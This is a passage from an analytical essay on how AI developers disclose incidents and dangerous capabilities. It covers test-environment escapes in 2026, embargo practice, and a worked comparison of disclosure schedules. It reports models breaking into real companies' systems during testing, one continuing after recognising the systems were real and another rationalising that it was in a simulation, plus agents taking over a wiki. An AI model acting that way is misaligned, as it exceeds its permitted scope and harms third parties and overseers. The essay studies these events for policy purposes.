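After Meta's announcement a week later, Maundrill quoted Tim Hudson, president of the security software project OpenSSL, who saw "a recurring pattern" and thought that people could no longer dismiss the cases as isolated. Hudson was also counting the Hugging Face breach and the British institute's incident, which were separate. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio thought it suspicious that several companies had found "the exact same problem" at the same time, and took it as either a stunt or a sign that they had not been paying attention. A simpler explanation for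 the timing was that one supplier had told its clients about one fault within a few days.

The common cause was partly public, since Anthropic had named Irregular from the start. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) linked the three companies' cases to Irregular on 7 August, and OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) listed them as a single event three days later. A careful reader could therefore have understood most of the story by mid-August, but each new announcement was still reported as another failure. On 19 September, the headline of Moon's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (2026) presented Google's case as one more escape, although the article noted that a testing partner's misconfiguration was to blame.

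Counting a shared fault several times can badly distort an estimate of risk. Suppose an official thinks a typical testing environment has either a 10% or a 50% chance of failing in a given year, and considers the two equally likely. If four developers with four independent environments all report failures, the official should become 99.8% confident in the higher figure. If all four were using one environment, their reports could be word for word the same, but there has been only one failure and the official should be about 83% confident.

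The mistake could also lead officials to the wrong remedy. Constantin points out that if four developers had independently lost control of their models, the problem would be what the models can do, whereas one badly configured environment is a problem of managing suppliers. An official who believed the first explanation might demand limits on the models, when the second suggests inspecting the few firms that test models for everyone.

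Counting every announcement that summer would have given at least six failures: Hugging Face, the British institute and four at Irregular. Counting by cause gives three, which is still worrying for one summer, and the pattern Hudson described remains.

The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why some carried on once they had evidence that the systems were real. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned itself back into believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped, and Sabin reports that Google's model also stopped when it realised it had entered real companies' systems. Anthropic sees its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three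 uncontrolled cases.

A combined account could have given better evidence on that question, because several developers' models faced the same scenario and attacked the same website, which is unusually close to a controlled comparison. Instead, the developers published separately, each describing its own models' behaviour in its own terms, and Irregular said only that the case revealed nothing notable about any particular model.

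Irregular could have corrected the public's impression early without making Anthropic wait. On 30 July, it could have revealed the common cause without naming anyone by announcing that it had found the same fault in other clients' tests and that those clients would report separately. Some reporters would then have pressed every large developer to say whether it was one of the clients, which Google in particular might not have welcomed.

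### OpenAI's disclosure tracks

The next dispute began on 4 September, when researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks. It also observed that the episode did not fit neatly into the EU code's categories of security breaches and serious harm.

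OpenAI published its rules on 16 September, along with six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. As Fried and Sabin describe them, any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI will tell the public |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
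| Larger investigation | Later, with no fixed number of days |

Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. OpenAI may also publish a first notice before an investigation ends, though security, legal and other disclosure obligations can delay the details.

The rules would have done little to speed up the summer's first announcements. OpenAI published its Irregular case four business days after hearing of it, and Anthropic published its incidents four business days after identifying them. Google took about 35 business days. A six-day or 12-day limit would have required Google to publish in August, but only if Google had adopted the limit and decided that the case required disclosure.

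But OpenAI generally reserves the slowest track for complex cases involving third parties. This is sensible for a single company, which may need to warn victims and agree on the facts with a supplier. It also means that OpenAI could take the longest to disclose a fault in a shared supplier, the kind of problem most likely to affect several developers. OpenAI would then need to use its option to give early notice for rivals to get the kind of prompt that Anthropic received in July.

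Such deadlines also wouldn't coordinate announcements. If all four developers had followed a six-day limit in July, each would have counted from the day it learned of its own case, and none would have had to mention the others. OpenAI says it wants to develop common criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

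### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission's first known step was to send OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information through its AI Office, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed Euronews' reporting, the office found the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

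The public announcements were detailed enough to start Anthropic's search, but they did not give the regulator the information it needed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had hit organisations in the EU. A regulator may need to know where the victims are to decide what to investigate, although another developer can use a report without that information.

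By the Commission's own account, its October requests had not become an investigation by early December, although some reports called them one. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reported in October that it is disputed whether the AI Act applies. The act exempts research, and the models broke into other organisations during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission will have to depend largely on what developers choose to disclose about them.

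The reported requests concern OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's three incidents at Irregular. No request to Meta or Google has been reported, although their models reached the internet through the same supplier's mistake.

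## Embargoes: telling some parties early and everyone on a fixed date

The four developers whose models broke into real systems during Irregular's tests each chose their own announcement date. Makers of ordinary software often face a similar problem, because one flaw can affect many companies' products. They usually handle it with an embargo, in which the people who hear of the flaw early keep it private until a set date, when everyone publishes together. Security researchers call the whole process coordinated vulnerability disclosure. An essay from Aspen Digital traces it to the late 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University set up the coordinating body CERT/CC. Without such rules, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, vendors sometimes denied the flaws existed, and users suffered as a result.

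### From a private report to joint publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used program on 1 March. The process normally goes like this:

1. She reports the flaw privately to the vendor, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and confirms the flaw.
3. The vendor writes and tests a repair. If other companies' products contain the same code, the vendor, the researcher or a coordinator such as CERT/CC tells those companies too.
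4. They all agree on a publication date.
5. On that date the vendors release their repairs and the researcher publishes her account.

The companies have to release their fixes together because a fix reveals the flaw. An attacker can compare the new version of a program with the old one, see what changed, and attack any product whose maker is still working on its own fix.

If the vendor ignores the report or keeps asking for more time, a default deadline applies. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a repair exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, allows 90 days, with a short extension if a repair is almost ready. In the example, these deadlines would fall on 15 April and 30 May. Publishing without a repair can expose users to attack, but if researchers never did it, vendors could leave flaws unrepaired until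 someone else noticed them.

### What the date and the deadline replace

The publication date serves the same purpose as the shared clock in the dated notice. Each party acts when its own calendar shows the date, without needing to hear from the others that morning.

The parties still have to agree on the date. If the researcher proposes 30 May by email and will publish only if the vendor agrees, they face the two generals problem again, because every acknowledgement needs an acknowledgement of its own.

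A default deadline breaks this chain of acknowledgements because publication no longer depends on a reply. The researcher writes, "I will publish at noon on 30 May, whatever happens." Once the vendor has read this, it knows when it has to be ready, and the researcher will publish then whether or not she knows the vendor has read it. An acknowledgement from the vendor is still useful, since if none comes she can telephone or ask CERT/CC for help, but she doesn't need to confirm that she received it.

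Moving the date is harder, for the same reason that two developers could not safely call off a planned withdrawal by email. Suppose two vendors have the flaw, and one needs another two weeks to fix it. The researcher emails both to move the date to 13 June. If the second vendor never gets the email, it releases its fix on 30 May as originally planned and exposes the first vendor's customers. A conference call would avoid this.

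Since 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero has also announced which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but not the technical details. Companies that build on the product can then plan for a repair, though attackers also learn where to look.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The best-known test of a large embargo involved Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and carries them out early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory. An attacker can use these traces to read data that should be off limits, such as passwords. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's chips, while Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and ARM.

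Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the first of these problems to the three chip companies on 1 June 2017. The usual 90-day deadline would have fallen on 30 August, but AMD later told Congress that Google extended it twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January.

| Who | When they heard |
|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and ARM | From 1 June 2017 |
| Large operating-system and cloud companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon | During the embargo |
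| FreeBSD, a free operating system | Late December 2017 |
| CERT/CC, the US government's cyber response team, OpenBSD and many smaller cloud companies | When the news became public in January 2018 |

Intel told Congress that it had not informed the government because it had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of Intel's Chinese customers had heard about them before American officials did. Because the coordinators were left out, CERT/CC had to write public advice at short notice. It first told people to replace their processors, then changed this to installing updates. The smaller cloud companies had to begin their repairs while attackers were reading the same papers.

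The secret leaked gradually. Linux developers work in public, so outsiders noticed them rushing an unusually large change to the system's core. On 26 December an AMD engineer proposed exempting AMD's chips from the change and explained why they were safe, which hinted at how the attack worked. The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips on 2 January, and Google published the next day, six days early, because of the press reports and growing speculation.

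The embargo had held for seven months, and the largest cloud companies had protected many of their systems by the time it ended. Even so, later in January Intel had to tell customers to stop installing some of its updates because they were making computers restart. Other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology, had independently found the flaws during 2017. When several teams can find the same flaw within months, attackers may find it too, and each extension of an embargo gives them more time.

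### What a leak does to the parties' knowledge

During an embargo, each company relies on the others to stay silent until the agreed date. If a newspaper reports on the finding a week early, each company can read the article, but it doesn't know whether the others have read it or whether they think it reveals enough to end the embargo. A company that sticks to the date while others publish leaves its customers without a fix or an explanation. So each has a reason to publish as soon as it thinks another is about to.

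It would be better to let one coordinator end the embargo early than to rely on a rule that it ends "if details become public", because companies can disagree about what counts as details. The coordinator would post the new end time, such as six o'clock that evening, on a page that every member has promised to check every few hours. The post would then work like a dated notice with a much shorter delay.

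If an attacker obtains the finding and nobody notices, the companies' expectations of one another do not change. They keep preparing for the original date and remain sure that nobody else has the finding. They no longer know this by Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge, because it is no longer true.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A leak of this second kind happened in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than almost all humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic offered the model to eight named companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations, so they could test and secure their own systems. The National Security Agency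 (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, also had access, as did the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

This was staged disclosure of a tool that could find many flaws, so no single repair date could apply to all of them. An organisation that used the model to find a flaw could report it to the vendor in the usual way, and each report would have its own deadline.

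On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the programme. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at another company to work out where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

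The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that nobody would notice it. Meanwhile, the organisations in the programme had no reason to doubt that only approved users had access. A company might have postponed difficult repairs because it thought outsiders wouldn't get such a model for months, when they already had it.

If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among 48 organisations would be about 38%. But this leak came from a contractor, so counting only the listed organisations would have missed its source. Still, a public release would have given everyone access on the first day, and SiliconANGLE reported no attacks by the group. The episode is a reason to count contractors as recipients and to tell defenders quickly when access leaks.

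The Aspen Digital essay objects instead that developers alone decide who gets this kind of access. No single company knows all the equipment in power grids, telephone networks and banks, so a developer may leave out organisations that need protection. Those left out also cannot tell whether the developer considered them unimportant, overlooked them or had closer relationships with others. The essay recommends public rules on who is eligible, what they must do with their access and in what order they get it. Its authors work for Comcast, a communications company that could benefit from such rules, but the point about gaps in coverage is sound. Public rules would also let outsiders estimate who already has a model without seeing the full list.

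### Anthropic's lattice results

Anthropic's disclosure of its 2026 cryptography findings was closer to an ordinary embargo. The first finding, in July, concerned HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American cryptographic standards, was considering HAWK as protection against future quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

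Before publishing, Anthropic coordinated with HAWK's designers and gave advance copies to government and industry partners (The Quantum Insider, *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*, 2026). It also announced the result on NIST's forum on the day of publication (The Hacker News, 2026). This was an easy case because nobody was using HAWK yet and, as Anthropic pointed out, no production software had to change.

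The November results concerned lattice cryptography, which protects data with problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two widely used NIST standards meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind these standards. Anthropic shared its results with several cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG is a new panel that says it advises on how to disclose a broken system and communicate with those it affects.

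Rumours spread throughout those two weeks. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes false claims on social media that someone had broken RSA, an older system that still protects much of the internet. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* also mentions vague posts by employees. Readers could tell there was a finding but not what it was, so many guessed at something worse.

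Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, one of the reviewers, said that Anthropic moved publication from 25 to 27 November and then to 30 November, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview. Drake thought the leaks were accidental and blamed them on there being too many reviewers, who used ordinary workplace software instead of encrypted messages. A shared workspace lets reviewers see who else is involved, which separate letters would not. But a small encrypted group would also let them do this, with fewer people who could leak something by accident.

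CIRG became public on 29 November, when nobody had confirmed a practical break (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Anthropic published four papers the next day, and CIRG published its assessment the same day as the papers, so anyone alarmed by them could immediately read what 21 specialists had concluded. For the NIST standards, the panel found that the new attack needed vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even for the smallest versions. It expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards.

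Official reactions took longer. By 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had repeated the advice to keep migrating, and it did not change its timetable, Woollacott (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The public statements do not establish whether either agency had seen the papers in advance. If NIST had seen them, it could have published its assessment on 30 November and spared the people who rely on its standards three days of uncertainty.

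### A second secret in the same week

The NSA and two other US agencies had already revealed on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

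| Date | Lattice results | Unpublished findings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic shares them with several reviewers | – |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes; CIRG publishes its assessment | – |
| 1 December | NCSC advice appears | – |
| 2 December | – | US agencies reveal that the findings exist |
| 3 December | NIST publishes its view | NCSC confirms that they are separate from the lattice results |
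| 5 December | – | Anthropic and OpenAI reveal that each found weaknesses |

The two were easy to confuse. The lattice results raised a theoretical doubt about the new standards, while the unpublished findings were a reason to leave the old systems sooner, so a company that confused them might have delayed the move that would protect it. The NSA did not say whether its warning was connected to the lattice papers. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the next day that the two were separate, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse added that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

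Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Because both reported to the same government, officials could see that two companies had found weaknesses independently. That is useful evidence about how long a secret might last, even if the weaknesses differed.

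A warning about what to replace often helps attackers work out where to look, and the official advice revealed part of the secret this way. On the day it appeared, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared its wording with the NSA's standing recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many websites and messaging apps, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The AMD engineer's explanation had given outsiders a similar clue in 2017.

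Vague warnings also cause problems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, lists incompatible guesses by prominent people about one such warning. Some named elliptic curves, others included RSA, and a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the advice. Soghoian fears that companies will rush the change and break important systems. As he understands it, cryptographers who know the details have promised secrecy, so they cannot correct the guesses. He wants the government to brief more cryptographers and allow them to speak.

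Neither the government nor the companies have announced a date for revealing more. A standard 90-day deadline would be too short. If it started on 2 December, it would expire on 2 March 2027, but Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of that year, and Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Two dates might work better, an early one for naming the affected systems and a much later one for publishing the attack. Engineers could then start with the affected systems, and researchers would know when they could check the government's account.

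Without a fixed date, outsiders have to trust the people who already know, some of whom may benefit from the secret. The NSA could use a weakness in foreign communications until someone repaired it. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the agency had halted the companies' cryptography research and proposed a "first look" at findings from any work that continued. An early look would help the agency protect American networks, but without a time limit it could also delay everyone else's warning indefinitely.

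### How a finding about a model differs from a software bug

Some findings about AI models are easier to handle than software bugs. When a developer adds a filter to a model that runs on its own servers, the fix reaches every user at once, and attackers get no patched file to compare with the old one. An embargo on a dangerous prompt might therefore need to last only days. But a filter may block one wording of the prompt and miss another, so the developer can seldom be as sure as a software vendor that the fix works.

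A dangerous capability may have no fix. If a model is very good at breaking into computers, the developer can restrict access, but lasting protection comes from thousands of other organisations fixing their own systems. The useful deadline is then the day somebody else is likely to have a similar model. If that is six months away, defenders have six months at most, even if everyone keeps the embargo.

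The list of recipients is also harder to draw up for AI than for software. A software vendor can often search its records for products that contain the faulty code, but an AI developer usually can't inspect a rival's training data or unreleased models, and the rival may not know that it has the same problem. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) bases its version of the clearinghouse proposal partly on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but a clearinghouse would have to notify companies that might have the problem as well as those that certainly do.

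Telling those companies early can help them compete. Suppose a developer discovers that a new training method makes its models much better at hacking. A rival that hears this can test its own models for the same ability, but it also learns that the method works and may copy it. Its engineers would still know this even if the rival promised to use the warning only for safety. The developer could reduce this problem by sharing the test that revealed the ability and leaving out the training method. The rival could then check its models the same day, and the developer would have less to lose by warning it early.

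## Private, staged and simultaneous disclosure compared on one example

A developer that decides to share a finding must also choose whom to tell first and what to tell each recipient about the others. A hypothetical example can show how much these choices matter, because it keeps the danger and the companies the same and changes only the schedule.

### An invented finding

At noon on day 0, a developer called Aster confirms that its public model can take over the control systems of water-treatment plants. Two rivals, Birch and Cedar, train their models in much the same way, so their models can probably do it too. Aster must tell both rivals and two regulators. The regulators, one at home and one overseas, advise the water companies an attacker might target.

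The case rests on five assumptions:

- Everyone reads a notice within a day, and all five parties have common knowledge of this.
- Aster needs two days to build a filter that blocks the capability. Each rival needs a day to run Aster's test on its own model and then two more to build a filter.
- After running the test, a rival could also suspend its model's ability to operate other computers until the filter is ready. This would end the danger from that model immediately but cost the company customers. Each rival will do it only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will too, the threshold from the earlier example of a joint suspension.
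- Each regulator needs three days to write advice for water companies.
- Aster needs seven days to prepare a full public report.

A model is "open" while it has the capability, has no filter and is not suspended. Each day a model is open counts as one model-day of exposure.

Aster can choose between three schedules. Under the **private** schedule, it writes to the other four separately at noon on day 0, mentions no other recipient and publishes nothing. Under the **staged** schedule, it sends all four the same dated notice at noon on day 0. The notice names every recipient, invites them to a joint call at noon on day 2 and sets publication for noon on day 7. Under the **simultaneous** schedule, Aster tells nobody until its report is ready. On day 6 it asks the other four to watch for an announcement at noon on day 7. It publishes the report at that time and holds a joint call at noon on day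 8.

A real company might send its private letters on different days. Sending them all on day 0 separates the effect of their content from the effect of their timing.

### Ten days under each schedule

Each row describes the situation from noon on the day shown until the next row begins.

| Schedule | Day | Who knows | Knowledge among the five | Gap between first and last recipient | What becomes possible | Open models |
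|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0 | Aster and early readers | Not yet mutual | Up to a day | Aster starts its filter | 3 |
| | 1 | All five | Level one | Up to a day | Separate tests, repairs and official advice | 3 |
| | 2 | All five | Level one | Up to a day | Aster's filter works | 2 |
| | 4–10 | All five | Level one | Up to a day | Rivals' filters work; each regulator's advice is ready | 0 |
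| Staged | 0 | Aster and early readers | 24-hour common knowledge once anyone has read the notice | Up to a day | Aster starts its filter | 3 |
| | 1 | All five | Common knowledge | Up to a day | Tests, repairs and joint official advice | 3 |
| | 2 | All five | Common knowledge, now including test results | None on the call | Aster's filter works; rivals suspend together | 0 |
| | 4 | All five | Common knowledge | None | Filters replace the suspension; advice is ready | 0 |
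| | 7–10 | The public | Common knowledge | None | Water companies act on the advice | 0 |
| Simultaneous | 0 | Aster | One party knows | – | Aster starts its filter | 3 |
| | 2 | Aster | One party knows | – | Aster's filter works | 2 |
| | 7 | The public | Common knowledge | Minutes | Tests, repairs and official advice begin | 2 |
| | 8 | The public | Common knowledge, now including test results | None on the call | Rivals suspend together | 0 |
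| | 10 | The public | Common knowledge | None | Filters replace the suspension; advice is ready | 0 |

Total exposure is 10 model-days under the private schedule, 6 under the staged one and 18 under the simultaneous one.

Birch and Cedar have working filters on day 4 whether they receive private letters or the staged notice. The difference of four model-days between the two methods comes entirely from the joint suspension, which neither rival will risk without knowing whether the other has been warned.

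The staged notice makes the finding common knowledge at noon on day 1, before anyone speaks. The call adds the test results, which a notice sent on day 0 could not have included. Each rival hears that the other's model has the problem and what the other has decided to do about it. For antitrust reasons, their lawyers would probably want each company to announce its own decision rather than negotiate it with the other.

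The simultaneous schedule does badly only because the report takes a week. If the report took T days, exposure would be two model-days for Aster and T + 1 for each rival, or 2T + 4 in all. A three-day report would give the same exposure as the private letters, and a one-day report the same as the staged notice. Even with a one-day report, attackers would know of the capability for a day while two models were still open.

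The regulators' advice is ready on day 4 under both the private and staged schedules. With private letters, neither regulator knows that the other has been told, and there is no publication date. The home regulator might publish its advice on day 4, and its overseas counterpart could learn of this from a newspaper. Under the staged schedule, the regulators have three more days to compare drafts. Under the simultaneous schedule, water companies wait for advice until day 10, three days after attackers learn of the finding.

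### When something goes wrong

The same schedules can be tested by changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Private | Staged | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 model-days | 6 | 18 |
| Cedar's notice goes unread | 16 by day 10, and rising | 8 | 18 |
| The finding leaks on day 3 | 10, of which 2 after the leak | 6, none after the leak | 10, of which 2 after the leak |
| Cedar disputes the finding | 16 by day 10, and rising | 10 | 22 |
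| Aster finds on day 3 that it was wrong | Four separate corrections | One correction, and a day's lost business for two rivals | Nobody outside Aster has heard |

**An unread notice.** Suppose a spam filter catches Cedar's copy of the notice. Under the private schedule, nobody notices, and Cedar's model is still open on day 10. Aster could prevent this by asking for a reply, so the failure is partly due to carelessness. Under the staged schedule, the others wrongly believe on day 1 that the finding is common knowledge. This does no harm, because nobody suspends anything before the call. When Cedar doesn't join the call, Aster phones Cedar, and both rivals suspend a day late. A public release hardly depends on the email, because a customer or journalist would probably alert Cedar within hours.

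If the finding leaks on day 3 under the staged schedule, the rivals have already suspended their models, so attackers find none open. The five parties can publish that evening, although the official advice will take another day. Under the simultaneous schedule, if Aster responds to the same leak by moving its call to day 4, Birch and Cedar hear four days sooner and exposure falls from 18 model-days to 10. The simultaneous schedule is hard to recommend when a leak improves its result, although it does make leaks less likely because nobody outside Aster knows of the finding before publication.

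Suppose Cedar disputes the finding because it runs the test and wrongly concludes that its model is safe. After a private letter, it may tell only Aster, in which case neither regulator learns that one model remains open. On the staged call, everyone hears Cedar's objection. Birch no longer expects Cedar to suspend, so it carries on until its filter is ready on day 4. The home regulator has the test repeated, which takes two days, and Cedar suspends when the result comes in. Under the simultaneous schedule, the same dispute begins on day 8 in public, so attackers can try Cedar's model.

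**A false finding.** Waiting is best in this case. If Aster discovers on day 3 that its test accidentally gave the model a password, a company on the simultaneous schedule can drop the matter quietly. Under the staged schedule, Birch and Cedar will already have lost a day's business. Aster must also call off a planned publication, and a second call would be a safer way to do this than an email. Aster could spend a day repeating the test before it writes to anyone, but that would raise exposure for a true finding from 6 model-days to 8.

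The simultaneous schedule degrades least from its own starting point, since neither a lost email nor a leak makes it worse. But its exposure starts so high that the staged schedule still has the lowest exposure in every case where the finding is true. The private schedule is the most fragile because nobody can tell when something has gone wrong.

### The case for telling everyone at once

One argument for simultaneous disclosure is that it stops any recipient from gaining a lead over the others. A rival that hears early could advertise its model as safe before a competitor has begun repairs, and a government that hears early could use a weakness before others can defend against it. But Aster also has a lead, which lasts seven days under the simultaneous schedule and at most one day under the staged schedule. Water companies, which are on nobody's private list, hear on day 7 under both.

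Simultaneous release also removes doubt about who knows. A dated notice does the same for the recipients it names, but Aster has to choose them. A fourth developer might have the same problem without Aster suspecting it, and only a public announcement would reach that company, much as OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search.

The third advantage is that outsiders can see a common cause. A single report from Aster, Birch and Cedar would avoid the confusion that the separate Irregular announcements caused. They can also publish that report on day 7 under the staged schedule, however, so this advantage justifies coordinating the publication but not delaying the warning.

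### The case against

A simultaneous release has to wait for the slowest party. If five parties must each finish some material, and each independently has an 80% chance of being ready by day 7, the chance that all five are ready by then is only about 33%. One option is to fix the date and publish whatever exists by then. Another is to send a short warning first and the details later, which is sensible but makes the disclosure staged rather than simultaneous.

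Regulators also lose time to prepare. They could write some advice in advance, such as how a water company can disconnect its remote controls. This would help a good deal against foreseeable attacks, but less where a defence takes months to develop. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* gives the example of an open-source biological design tool that becomes meaningfully better at designing pathogens. Early reports would let governments follow such progress and develop countermeasures gradually. That preparation may be the main protection, since nobody can recall an open-source tool.

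The most serious objection is that attackers learn of the danger at the same time as defenders. Aster could leave out its method, as OpenAI did when it announced the Hugging Face breach. That works well when the danger depends on one unusual prompt, but less well for a general capability, because anyone who reads that the models can break into water plants can ask them to do it.

All three objections are much weaker if "everyone" means the five parties and not the public. Aster could brief the five together on day 0 and publish later. They would then have common knowledge immediately, without waiting the day that the staged notice allows for reading.

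### A nuclear agency that must tell every member

Governments have used a hub of this kind for decades. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, they adopted a treaty on warning one another about nuclear accidents. Its text is in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), and its hub is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

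The duty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must also "promptly" provide any details it has, such as the cause, the weather and the protective measures. The IAEA must then inform all parties to the treaty and all its own members. Each party must keep a contact point on duty at all times, and the IAEA shares the list of contact points.

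Because the IAEA must forward the notice, a country that notifies it can count on every member hearing, and each member that receives the message knows that the others will get it too. Private notices don't provide this assurance. If the agency always forwards notices and its messages always arrive, sending the notice and receiving it co-occur, in Gonczarowski and Moses' sense. The accident is then event-based common knowledge, even if ministries read the message at different times. But the treaty sets no deadline in hours and requires no acknowledgement, so its text alone could not support a plan in which countries must act within a day of one another.

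The IAEA shared information quickly after the Fukushima accident in 2011. According to the IAEA (2011), the earthquake struck at 05:46 UTC on 11 March, and the agency activated its emergency system at 06:42, after a warning from its own seismic safety centre. It reached the Japanese regulator at 07:21, posted a first message to all members on a restricted website at 08:06 and issued a press statement at 08:30. Governments could therefore read the same message within two hours and 20 minutes of the earthquake, 24 minutes before the public statement. Japan supplied its information under the treaty's article on voluntary notices, so this success is little evidence of how well the compulsory duty works.

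Governments responded differently even though the information was shared. NEA News reported that 28 countries advised their citizens in Japan to follow the Japanese government's recommendations, while 12 advised theirs to leave an 80-kilometre zone around the plant. Birch and Cedar could likewise receive the same notice and disagree about how to respond.

### When no country comes forward

The IAEA can forward only the information it receives. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected small amounts of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance not normally found in air. The treaty requires the source country to notify the IAEA, but no country had done so, according to *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a statement from the French nuclear regulator, ASN. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* reports that the Russian nuclear facility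 Mayak denied responsibility.

The treaty makes such silence easier because the country where an event happens judges whether it counts as an accident. National officials acknowledged this in the IAEA's *Report of the First Meeting of the Competent Authorities* (2001). A country could have convinced itself that such small amounts would not affect anyone else's safety.

The other members still discovered a good deal by pooling their data. The IAEA collected about 400 measurements. Several European organisations combined readings with weather data and concluded that the release had probably begun between the Volga and the Urals, according to ENSREG's *2017*, a statement from Europe's nuclear regulators. This was fact discovery in Halpern and Moses's sense, since no single station could have located the source. But an international commission set up by a Russian institute met twice in 2018 without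 reaching a joint conclusion, and the European regulators' request for on-site measurements failed.

Secrecy caused a further problem. The IAEA's reports of 13 October were for officials only, but a Russian energy blog leaked them six days later with an article arguing that they cleared Russia. Safecast, which monitors radiation independently, maintains that they did not. If the agency had set a publication date, like Aster's day 7, it could have planned to explain the figures itself.

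An AI developer that stayed silent would be harder to catch. Radioactive dust drifts across borders, where any country with the right equipment can detect it, but a dangerous capability in an unreleased model leaves no such trace. Even after the model is released, only someone who runs the right test would find the capability. A disclosure hub for AI would therefore need evaluators who can look for problems themselves, as well as a duty on developers to report.

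### Testing whether anyone is listening

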